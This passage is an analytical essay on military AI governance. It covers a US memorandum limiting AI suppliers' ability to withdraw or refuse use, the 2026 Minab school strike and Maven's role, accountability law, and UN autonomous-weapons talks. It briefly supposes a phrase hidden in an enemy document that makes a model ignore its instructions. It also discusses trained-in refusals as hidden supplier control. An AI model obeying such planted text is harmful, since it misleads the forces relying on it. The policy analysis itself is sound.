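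A refusal trained into a model falls somewhere in between. If the Pentagon tested the model, found the refusal and accepted delivery, it knew about the refusal and approved it. A refusal that nobody discovered before a war would look much more like the hidden control that section 2(c) is meant to exclude.

In October 2026, SpaceX slowed a communications service that Ukrainians were using. The rule would not have helped them, because it protects only AI systems that American forces use.

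### Ending contracts, and the exceptions

Under Section 3(b), the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and other agency heads must, as far as the law permits, end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policy. This applies even if the company is only a subcontractor. Agencies can terminate for default, meaning the company broke its obligations, or for convenience, which requires no fault and normally leaves the government paying for work already done.

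The text does not define a pattern or entitle the company to a hearing. A single refusal to sign a contract would hardly count as repeated conduct, but a supplier that turned down the same term in several negotiations might be at risk. Besides availability, the policy covers misuse. It forbids agencies to develop or use AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, so in principle a company could lose its contracts for helping with illegal spying. However, the agency that benefited from the spying, or a superior, would have to decide to punish the company.

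Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year where national security requires the relationship, such as for testing, sharing threat intelligence or an urgent operation. They must report each waiver in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days. A waiver would let an agency keep a product it could not quickly replace, as the Pentagon could not quickly replace Claude.

### Should a company be able to withdraw?

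The first argument for the rule is that officers who plan an operation around a tool need to know it will work when they use it. Disputes over terms can wait until no lives depend on the outcome. SpaceX's restrictions in Ukraine show what can happen otherwise. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief responsible AI officer, identifies the underlying weakness as the government's dependence on technology it did not design and cannot replicate (Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*).

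Supporters can also appeal to democratic command, as Hegseth did against Anthropic. Section 2(c) does not compel anyone to sell, so a company with moral objections can stay out, as Anthropic's more careful critics said it should have done.

But a company's power to withdraw its technology can stop abuses that a government's own officials tolerate. Microsoft used this power against an Israeli surveillance unit in 2025. Under a rule like section 2(c), it would have needed permission from the government whose conduct it objected to. The memorandum instead makes commanders and agency heads accountable, but it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who presented the 2023 autonomy directive, welcomes the memorandum's emphasis on human responsibility but warns that this works only if the people in charge respect checks and balances. He doubts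 that many people trust the present White House to do so. The privacy group EPIC says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the text merely "pays lip service" to constitutional rights.

Safety updates are a more practical problem. Suppose a company learns that a certain phrase, hidden in an enemy document, makes its model ignore instructions. The company has a repair within hours but must wait while the Pentagon decides whether the change is material and tests it. The delay leaves soldiers exposed, but an untested repair could break something else, so the Pentagon has good reason to check. Contracts could provide a fast way to make urgent repairs and a way to undo them, which would meet most of this objection without giving the company an off switch.

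The effect on companies' bargaining power is harder to repair. OpenAI says it can terminate its contract if the Pentagon breaks it, but that threat loses most of its force if the military can keep using the model afterwards. A company would have influence mainly before signing, when it knows least about future uses, and at renewal, when it has come to rely on the income. Some companies may decide not to sell to the military at all. Horowitz asks how the United States benefits from losing one of the world's leading AI companies.

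As a compromise, a company could withdraw after a delay. The government could keep using the last approved version for a fixed period, perhaps the six months that Trump allowed for removing Claude, and would then have to stop. That would protect an operation in progress and preserve the company's right to end the relationship. It would not stop an abuse during that period, so anyone who values withdrawal as a way to stop abuse immediately would still object.

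Nguyen thinks the memorandum leaves open the main question of whether the company, the executive branch, the courts or Congress sets the limits. He wants Congress to set them. That would answer the complaints about unelected company executives and about an administration that interprets its own powers.

### Contract rules since June

NSPM-11 called for a policy on governing AI in national security systems and a classified annex by 3 September, and for new purchasing procedures by 3 October. Two sets of contract rules that became public in the autumn deal with similar matters but have different origins.

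On 20 October the Pentagon issued template contract clauses for "unbiased AI". They implement Trump's 2025 order against "woke" AI, not NSPM-11. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* reports that a supplier must answer a written complaint about a model's output within 15 business days. Buyers may also ask about training, content moderation and other safeguards, which could reveal some built-in refusals before the military relies on a model. But The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026) points out that the budget office memo behind the clauses does not apply to national security systems and only encourages agencies to follow it there. It is therefore uncertain how far the clauses apply on classified networks.

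The other set comes from the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the civilian government. Its first draft, in March, would have required an irrevocable licence to use a company's AI for all legal purposes, according to Reuters' *US draws up strict AI guidelines amid Anthropic clash, FT reports* (2026). A supplier could not have withdrawn permission later, whatever the government did with the product. GSA revised the text after heavy criticism from industry and put the final clause into force on 19 October. The clause's requirements include notices of model changes and security incidents and planning for the end of a contract, according to Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026). The clause covers only GSA's own purchases of large language models, and even there a contractor that builds on another company's model has to get the information about changes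 and incidents from the developer.

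## The Minab school strike and who answers for a wrongful attack

The Pentagon and its AI suppliers have argued mostly about what the military may do with a model, and much less about who is accountable when an attack kills the wrong people. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, US missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab during school hours. American officers had used the Maven Smart System to prepare targets for that day.

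### What happened at the school

Two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh school and its grounds. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* puts the number of dead at 156. Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries an investigation by Bloomberg, gives more than 150, including at least 123 children. Claims from the first weeks ran as high as 180. These figures depend largely on Iranian officials, and an Iranian-American journalist quoted in Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* complained that nobody independent had confirmed them. Researchers at Human Rights Watch did match some of the names to body bags and coffins, according to Kumar (2026), in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*

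The United States almost certainly fired the missiles. Investigators identified a Tomahawk in video from the scene, and no other country in the war was known to have Tomahawks. President Trump at first blamed Iran, but officials told Bloomberg that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the missiles were American. The Pentagon has never formally accepted responsibility.

The building had once been part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. By September 2016 a wall separated it from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. An American intelligence analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Central Command's officers worked from the old record from the Defense Intelligence Agency.

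Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation described further missed chances to the Los Angeles Times. The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, which left less time to check each one. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the Minab site. Such reviews were routine but not compulsory, and it is uncertain whether one would have prompted a warning. But a review would have included mapping the civilian surroundings, and the school had murals and a website.

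Forensic Architecture (2026), a research group at Goldsmiths, University of London, argues that American forces also had time to notice the mistake before they struck the area again that afternoon. Accounts of the timing differ. The timing matters legally because attackers must call off an attack once they learn the target is civilian.

### The inquiries

In March Hegseth announced an investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. The inquiry is administrative, not criminal, and its role is to find facts and recommend action. By September it had been nearly complete for several months, according to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relayed a CNN report that the military had also delayed a related review of the intelligence. The Pentagon still described the matter as under investigation in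 November, when Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth. One of the articles cited the cuts to civilian protection and the deaths at the school.

Within a week, Human Rights Watch (2026) called the attack unlawful and asked for a war crimes investigation. After the first leaks from the military inquiry, Human Rights Watch (2026) concluded in a second statement that the violation "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". Amnesty International (2026) found that the United States had broken the law by failing to take all feasible precautions, and also called on Iran to move civilians away from military sites to the extent possible.

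In September a UN fact-finding mission on Iran went further and found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the strike was a war crime. It had interviewed 73 people and studied satellite images, photographs and videos. The mission said the failure to update the target record and confirm the building's use "went beyond mere negligence", the Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports. The mission is not a court, so its finding is not legally binding, but prosecutors could use its evidence. The White House responded that Iran was the only party in the war to have committed war crimes.

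### What is known about AI's part

The public evidence about AI comes mainly from anonymous officials, and it supports less than many commentators have assumed:

| Question | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Did the weapon choose its own target? | No. Officers gave the missiles coordinates |
| Did AI mistake the school for a base? | There is no sign of this. The wrong label came from an old intelligence record |
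| Did the site pass through Maven? | Yes, according to officials involved in the investigation |
| Did AI put it on the first day's list? | Unclear. It became a recommended target after staff entered it into Maven, but nobody has explained publicly how far software ranked it |
| Did staff trust the software too much? | Some did, according to the same officials |
| Did anyone use Claude on this target? | Unknown |

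The officials said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and check for reasons to disqualify the target. This suggests that the earlier version checked less than those staff expected.

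Other evidence complicates that account. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026), an interview with the legal researcher Marta Bo, describes targeting platforms as already able to flag old data if planners configure them to. CNN reported in July that military intelligence systems had warned users that the information about the site was out of date. If CNN is right, it would matter a great deal at a trial whether the Maven users saw the warning and carried on, or whether it was in a system they did not consult, as the analyst's note from 2019 was.

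Early leaks from the military inquiry blamed human error, not technology. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, objects that the two are hard to separate when software shapes how people handle intelligence. The objection has some merit, because staff used to spend hours preparing a list of proposed targets and did much of that work in minutes before the attack on Iran. Someone who spends hours on a list may happen to find a school's website. But the old record would have been just as wrong in a paper file, and hurried staff have bombed the wrong buildings without AI.

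In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, and that such use would not have crossed its limits. Both statements fit what is known, since Anthropic cannot see how the Pentagon uses Claude and neither of its two limits covered software that helps officers choose targets abroad. The restrictions Anthropic asked for would not have prevented the strike on the school, even if the Pentagon had accepted all of them.

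### The state

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this rule in Article 4 of its 2001 articles on state responsibility, which treats the conduct of a state's organs as the state's own. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that this applies whether a person or a machine performed the act. The United States is therefore responsible for any breach at Minab, whether the mistake began with an analyst, with Maven or with Claude.

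It would be harder to hold a state responsible if a private company had carried out the attack. Under Article 8, a state is responsible for private actors only if it instructed, directed or controlled them, and the International Court of Justice has defined control narrowly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for everything the Nicaraguan Contras did, even though it had financed and equipped them and selected targets for them. This rule may matter more as companies run more of the military's systems themselves.

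Boothby (2026), in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack*, writes that the strike appears to have breached the rules against attacking civilians and civilian objects, which he considers binding on the United States even though it never joined Additional Protocol I. The best American defence is the standard in the Pentagon's law of war manual, which is whether people acted in good faith on the information available to them at the time. An officer who saw only the old record could honestly have believed that the building was military.

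That defence is stronger for the officer than for the state, because the United States as a whole had access to the analyst's note, years of satellite pictures and the school's public website. If a government could escape responsibility because one office did not know what another had recorded, it would have a reason to keep its databases separate. The duty to do "everything feasible" to verify a target makes most sense as a duty on the whole organisation.

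A state responsible for a wrongful attack owes full reparation, which can include compensation. The United States accepted a duty in the Hague Convention of 1907 to compensate for violations by its forces. But the families would have difficulty finding a court to hear their claims. American law shields the government from suits over combat in wartime and over injuries suffered abroad. Iran could sue at the International Court of Justice only if the United States had consented to the court's jurisdiction.

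Iran brought such a case after the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The two governments settled in 1996, and the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian dead without admitting legal liability. The United States has since withdrawn from a friendship treaty that Iran partly relied on in the case.

### Operators and commanders

A state can break the law of war without anyone committing a crime. Rona (2026), in *The Iranian School Strike*, stresses that not every violation is a war crime. Someone must have committed a serious violation with a guilty state of mind, and lawyers disagree about which states of mind are enough:

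- **Intent.** An officer knows that the building is a school and orders the strike anyway. Everyone agrees that this is a war crime, and nobody has produced evidence of it at Minab.
- **Recklessness.** An officer knows there is a substantial risk that the building is civilian and takes it without good reason. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this as enough in a 2003 judgment.
- **Negligence.** An officer should have noticed the risk but did not. This is generally not enough for a war crime.

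The UN mission classified the strike as reckless, finding that the United States had been "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". But this finding is about a state, and a prosecutor would have to show what a particular person knew.

Trust in software makes this harder to prove. Suppose an officer sees that a record is ten years old and approves the target because there is no time to check. That looks reckless. If the officer instead assumes that Maven would have flagged an old record, he or she may never think about the risk, and the approval looks merely negligent. Automation bias can therefore weaken the case against an individual while making the mistake more likely. Bo is more optimistic about a prosecution, arguing that the failure to verify was so obvious, and the result so foreseeable, that the people who chose the target could hardly deny having accepted the risk.

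American military law makes a conviction even less likely. Kumar, who works for Human Rights Watch, explains that "willfully" usually means deliberately under that law, which excludes recklessness. The military code also has no separate list of war crimes, so prosecutors would have to charge offences such as murder or manslaughter. They could instead charge dereliction of duty, which can be based on negligence, but it carries much lighter penalties and would classify the deaths of 120 children as a failure to perform a duty.

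Past cases give the families little reason to hope that anyone will be held accountable. After American aircraft repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military admitted that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. It decided that the violations were not war crimes because nobody had meant to hit a hospital, and it imposed only minor discipline. The International Criminal Court might judge such cases differently, but neither the United States nor Iran is a member.

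One way a commander can be responsible is through the doctrine of command responsibility. A commander is guilty of subordinates' crimes if he or she knew or should have known about them and failed to prevent or punish them. This doctrine is of limited use at Minab because it normally requires a subordinate to have committed a crime, and there is no such crime if each person in the chain was only careless.

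Commanders also have duties, and these fit the case better. A senior commander, unlike a junior officer, can require new satellite images of every site in southern Iran before any strike. Commanders can also slow the pace, or insist that someone check each site for civilians. Kumar therefore argues that responsibility for precautions can run up to the highest levels. She thinks investigators should examine Hegseth's cuts too. Convicting anyone for those cuts would be difficult, because they came long before the strike and might not have changed the outcome, but Congress can hold a defence secretary to account for such decisions.

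### The companies

A family that sued a supplier in an American court would probably begin with product liability law, which makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. The family could argue that Maven's design was defective because it passed on an old record without a warning, or that Palantir failed to tell users what the software did not check. Palantir could answer that the software worked as designed and that the government had supplied the bad data. People familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government keeps primary responsibility for data quality.

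The functions Palantir added after the strike show that a better check was possible. American rules of evidence generally bar plaintiffs from using later improvements to prove a defect, so that companies aren't discouraged from making them. But a court can admit evidence of those improvements for narrower purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the company disputes it.

Palantir would also have a defence that ordinary manufacturers lack. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned David Boyle, a Marine helicopter co-pilot who survived a crash at sea but drowned because, his father argued, the escape hatch opened outwards against the water. The Supreme Court decided, by five votes to four, that a military contractor is not liable for a design defect if three conditions hold:

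1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The court reasoned that the choice between safety and military performance belongs to the government, and that contractors would otherwise pass the cost of lawsuits on to it.

The defence is harder to apply to AI than to a helicopter hatch. The government may never have approved a precise specification for a commercial language model, whose behaviour comes from training that even its developer cannot fully describe. A supplier with staff on site could also struggle to show that it met the duty to warn. Palantir has employees at Central Command's headquarters who keep the software running. No public evidence shows they knew that officers were relying on Maven for a check it did not make, but if they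 did know and the company said nothing, it could hardly claim to have warned the government.

A lawsuit over Minab might fail before a court considered any of this. Families of passengers on the airliner that the *Vincennes* shot down sued the makers of the ship's Aegis air defence system. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court threw out the case, holding that neither the government nor its suppliers owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat, even by mistake. A court that followed *Koohi* would dismiss the Minab families' claims however badly a supplier had designed its product. The government could also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep the targeting records out of court.

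Complicity is a more serious accusation and harder to prove. A person who helps someone commit a war crime can also be guilty of it. In 2005 a Dutch court convicted the businessman Frans van Anraat of complicity in war crimes for selling Saddam Hussein's government chemicals that it used to make mustard gas. International tribunals have often required that the helper knew the assistance would contribute to a crime. The International Criminal Court's statute appears to set a stricter standard, requiring that the helper acted for the purpose of facilitating the crime.

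Van Anraat sold an ingredient for a weapon whose use was illegal in itself, whereas Maven and Claude have many lawful uses. A supplier can know that an army will use its software to choose targets without knowing that the army will attack a school. Nobody has shown that any supplier knew about the faulty record at Minab. But a company that keeps supplying the same tool after investigators have shown how it contributes to unlawful strikes will find it harder to claim it didn't know the next time.

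### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Lawyers can catch some of these problems earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the treaty but reviews its weapons under its own policies. It is disputed whether the duty covers software that only recommends targets. The words "means or method of warfare" are broad enough to include a system that changes how an army chooses whom to attack, and the Minab strike is a good reason to read them that way.

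A reviewer can assess a conventional shell largely by firing it, but the supplier holds much of the information needed to assess software. To review Maven properly, a lawyer would need to know how it treats the age of a record, which databases it does not consult, how often its image recognition is wrong and in what conditions, and what its ranking favours. The lawyer would also need to be told about updates, since Palantir's changes after the strike made Maven a different system from the one officers used in February.

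On the attack itself, Völkerrechtsblog argues that the duty to verify a target extends to the reliability of the AI system that helps identify it. An army can meet that duty only if its contracts give it the necessary information. Nayak and colleagues propose that states put an independent AI expert on review panels for autonomous cyber weapons and deposit the findings with the ICRC within 90 days. States would probably resist handing over such sensitive documents, but it seems modest to ask that an independent expert with a security clearance help review targeting software too.

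### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that autonomous weapons could leave nobody responsible for a war crime. He imagined an AI-controlled aircraft that decides, for reasons of its own, to bomb soldiers who are trying to surrender. Its programmers may have warned that it could behave unpredictably, and they could not control what it later learned. The commander did not choose the target, and the more independently the machine decides, the less fair it is to blame the commander. Punishing the machine would be meaningless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow believed that a war can be just only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, so he concluded that using such weapons is wrong.

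Critics answer that a commander who releases an unpredictable weapon is responsible for taking that risk. This reply is good when the commander knew the danger, but less so when testers and designers had sincerely vouched for the weapon. Minab does not fit Sparrow's case because people chose the target. Responsibility is hard to assign there because so many people contributed, most by failing to do something, and perhaps none did enough to be guilty of a crime.

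The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worried about the opposite outcome. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) she compared human operators to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. When an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest person, who often had little control, while the system and its makers escape scrutiny. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France flight 447. The Army board that wanted to reprimand a tactical director after Patriot destroyed the F/A-18 arguably misplaced blame in the same way.

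The officers who last approved the Minab target are the most exposed to blame. They may deserve some, but punishing them alone would ignore the roles of the analysts' separate databases, the commanders who set the pace and the secretary who cut the teams. Palantir's position that humans make the decisions and the government owns the data accurately describes its contracts, but it also shifts responsibility towards those officers.

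The law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a remedy that does not depend on finding a guilty individual. In *War Torts* (2016) she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations that nobody intended, and that states should be liable for them without proof of fault, as companies are for some dangerous activities. She later extended the idea to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Under her broader scheme, the Minab families could claim compensation without showing who had read which record. Having to pay would also give a government a financial reason to demand safer software from its suppliers. The main obstacle is that states would have to agree to the scheme, and those that fight most often would pay the most. Rich countries might also come to pay compensation rather than take more care over what they bomb.

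Defenders of existing law reply that it already assigns responsibility and fails only because evidence is secret and enforcement is weak. The Minab strike supports much of this argument. The state is responsible and its commanders had to take precautions, whatever part AI played. As Amnesty International put it, the military failed to take them "[w]hether the Pentagon used artificial intelligence or not". It would help to log how each targeting decision was made, as Bo recommends, because the logs could show whether an officer saw a warning and dismissed it. Publishing the Pentagon's own findings would also help.

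But some of the failure is in the law. If recklessness is not a crime under American military law, even perfect records of a reckless decision will not produce a war crimes conviction under that law. A family that can prove a defect still cannot recover damages from the manufacturer if *Koohi* applies. These rules are older than Maven and would equally protect people who planned a strike badly using paper maps. AI makes the rules matter more because it lets a small staff approve many more targets and gives each person another reason to believe that something else has checked them.

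## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Governments wrote most of the law that applies to the Minab strike long before software helped to choose targets. Since 2014 they have met in Geneva to discuss whether autonomous weapons, at least, need their own rules. Their experts agreed on a text in September 2026, and in November a conference of governments gave them two more years to turn it into an international instrument. The conference did not decide whether the instrument would be legally binding.

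### A convention that works by consensus

The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its detailed rules are in protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States choose which protocols to join, and supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons hope to add another protocol.

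CCW members decide by consensus, so one government can block what the other 127 want. In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), the organisation's deputy arms director, Verity Coyle, accuses some states of "weaponizing" this rule. The rule also gives the United States, Russia and China a reason to take part, because no majority can outvote them. When the CCW did not ban landmines or cluster munitions, campaigners turned to willing states, which negotiated separate treaties in 1997 and 2008. Those treaties made both weapons less acceptable, but none of the three powers joined either.

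After informal meetings, members set up a Group of Governmental Experts in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked it to agree on "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". That wording let governments that oppose a treaty work on the same document as those that want one. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" that he revised during the talks. After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as he recounts in the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

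### The definition

The December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon system as one or more weapons and other technology that work together and can find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. On the last day of the talks, In den Bosch read out the group's understanding of the final version. According to a United Nations transcript, he explained that the words "is capable of" govern the whole definition and that the group had rejected proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function.

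This test is stricter than the one in the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers, which covers only lasers "specifically designed" to blind. A manufacturer could not avoid the definition by describing a drone as mainly a reconnaissance aircraft. A drone would probably also count if the pilot picks each target in one mode and the software does so in another.

In den Bosch also distinguished between people identifying a particular formation themselves and people giving the system a category of target and letting it choose the individual objects. A system that chooses within a category meets the definition. The Pentagon's directive makes nearly the same distinction, so the radar-hunting drone in the two-kilometre square is autonomous under both.

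Lavender and the Maven Smart System appear to fall outside the definition, because they recommend targets but do not attack them. An instrument based on this text would therefore not have applied to the strike on the Minab school. But the definition covers weapons and technology that work together, so it could include some software far from the battlefield, such as a model in a data centre that sends targets directly to a missile unit.

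### Prohibitions, testing and human control

ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes the draft that the experts took into their final session. The draft's most important prohibition was on using autonomous weapons whose effects in an attack people cannot anticipate and limit as the law of war requires. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so this adds little for a careful lawyer, but it clarifies for engineers and weapons reviewers how the old rule applies to new technology. The radar-hunting drone might be allowed over empty farmland but probably not in a town full of buses.

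For autonomous weapons that remained legal, the same draft had rules covering their whole life, from design to use:

- testing in realistic and varied conditions;
- functions for identifying, selecting and attacking targets that are predictable and reliable enough;
- operation that people can trace and explain;
- human judgment and control, with four specific measures for putting them into practice.

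The last of these omits the word "meaningful". Varella (2025) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* that delegations were arguing over "context-appropriate human judgment and control" in September 2025. In den Bosch's summary of the final text presents control and judgment as a way "to ensure compliance" with the law that applies in armed conflict. Under that wording, a government that believes its weapon can comply with the law may conclude that it already has enough control. The people who coined "meaningful human control" wanted a standard that would also test such beliefs.

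Türkiye told the meeting that it understood the text's provisions on control to allow a weapon to act within mission parameters that a person had authorised beforehand, at least for purposes such as navigation and self-protection. It said the provisions did not require constant direct control. If other states read the text this way, the drone that loses its link at minute 15 could probably continue its mission. Türkiye added that wherever the text used "must", it described duties that states already had.

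Delegations changed the draft before adopting it, so the details in the Red Cross paper are only a guide to the final text. Austria complained afterwards that "a few delegations" had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign, accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text, according to Citizen Digital's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*.

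### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC supports the experts' text as a basis for a treaty but wants to add two rules. One would prohibit developing or using autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or have a target profile that represents people. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not create a serious risk of unlawful killing. The law protects fighters who are wounded or surrendering, and a machine would have to recognise that they had stopped fighting. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would obtain these weapons.

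The other rule would limit the targets of autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. Some civilian objects are lawful targets only while an army uses them. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian service before the strike. A tank does not change its status in this way, so the software has less to get wrong. Earlier versions of the rolling text contained this limit, but the July 2026 draft did not.

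The radar-hunting drone would be legal under both rules if its effects were predictable enough. The ban on targeting people would disadvantage some armies much more than others, especially one that is short of soldiers and faces infantry attacks, such as Ukraine's. The ICRC's case is still strong, because software can distinguish a radar vehicle from a lorry far more easily than a fighter from someone who has just surrendered.

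### Why some states want a treaty and others do not

Austria argues that without common rules, each country will interpret the law in its own way and the law will be weaker. It told the September meeting that "another deliberative mandate will not solve any outstanding issues". Most governments that want a treaty favour a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. Forty-two states backed this approach in ICT4Peace's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) and called the rolling text a sufficient basis for the experts' task.

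Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 organisations, also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that people cannot meaningfully control. It points out that such weapons are fairly cheap to make and could spread quickly. Its *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argues that armies are already using such weapons in Ukraine and that states still have time to act. According to its *Box IV* (2026), the campaign asked the experts at the March session to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from one part of the draft. Those words implied that the measures in that part went beyond what the law requires, and the campaign wanted those measures to become law.

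Russia sees no convincing argument for new prohibitions. Its delegate told the September meeting that the law of war already applies in full to weapons with AI, and that autonomous weapons have large advantages that could reduce the harm of war. Russia accepts that human control is important but wants each state to decide what form it takes, which would make control almost impossible for anyone else to assess. The argument about reducing harm is more serious, since a weapon that identifies its target better than a frightened soldier could save lives. But a treaty that bans only unpredictable weapons and those aimed at people would still allow much of that benefit.

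The United States proposed a five-year process in early October to produce a non-binding instrument, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"*. The ICRC and campaigners wanted a treaty within one year. American governments have long preferred voluntary commitments, and in 2023 Washington launched a political declaration on military AI that other states could endorse. The best argument for this approach is that governments can revise guidance as the technology changes, and that some governments that would refuse a treaty will accept guidance. However, governments can easily drop voluntary commitments.

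China told the September meeting that it supports developing rules within the CCW and wanted a "mutually acceptable" mandate. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations told Excélsior that China is being deliberately ambiguous, because it favours a binding instrument only "when conditions have matured". This allows China to appear more cooperative than Washington without accepting any limit on its own weapons.

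### The October vote and the November conference

On 29 October 2026 the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against it. China, Iran and Saudi Arabia were among those that abstained.

Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2024) reports similar majorities for earlier resolutions in the full Assembly, 152 to 4 in 2023 and 166 to 3 in 2024. The 2024 resolution only set up informal consultations, because the United States and a few others opposed negotiations. Two years later, almost as many governments voted for a stronger request, but the United States, which had voted for the 2024 text, opposed it.

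States that vote for negotiations do not always support a binding treaty. About 100 states support binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, and Stop Killer Robots counted just over 70 that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. Assembly resolutions are not binding, and no majority, however large, can impose a decision on a CCW conference.

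The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November until early on 21 November. Secretary-General António Guterres had asked it for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", according to Deen's *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (2026). Texas Public Radio's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations.

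The conference's president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate" (Yeni Şafak, *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*). The conference instead told the experts to "elaborate" an instrument within two years. The experts must also recommend its legal form and may propose a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told Texas Public Radio that governments were "pushing the can down the road".

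The experts now have to write an instrument, whereas their previous task was to list what one might contain, so "dead end" is too harsh a description. The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" may also matter less than the campaigners fear, because any state could have refused to adopt the result even under a negotiating mandate. Supporters of a treaty did lose an agreed goal, and opponents can now spend two years arguing about legal form as well as substance. If that happens, supporters could pursue a treaty outside the CCW, as supporters of a landmine ban did. Stop Killer Robots had already urged governments to start "with all those who are willing to do so".

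### What the text would ask of companies

The experts' text is addressed to states. The summary by In den Bosch covers testing, control and accountability but mentions no duties for companies. Acheson (2026) reported in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* that one delegation raised the issue at a consultation in January, asking for oversight of development and supply chains.

Most of the effects on companies would come through their contracts. Suppose a government buys a model that recognises vehicles and puts it in a drone. To show that the drone is predictable, traceable and properly tested, officials would need the supplier to provide error rates, details of the training images and notice of every update. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a March event at which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute presented procurement as the stage when states put such conditions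 into practice. At that stage, buyers specify how people and machines will work together, and lawyers review the weapon. The institute also found that states are changing their procurement to adopt military AI faster, and it wants them to write their legal duties into the process at the same time.

Türkiye insisted in its statement that nothing in the report requires anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data, and a dispute over this is likely. The condition is reasonable if it concerns sharing with rival governments. But if companies could also use it against their own customers, the customers could not carry out the tests that the text calls for.

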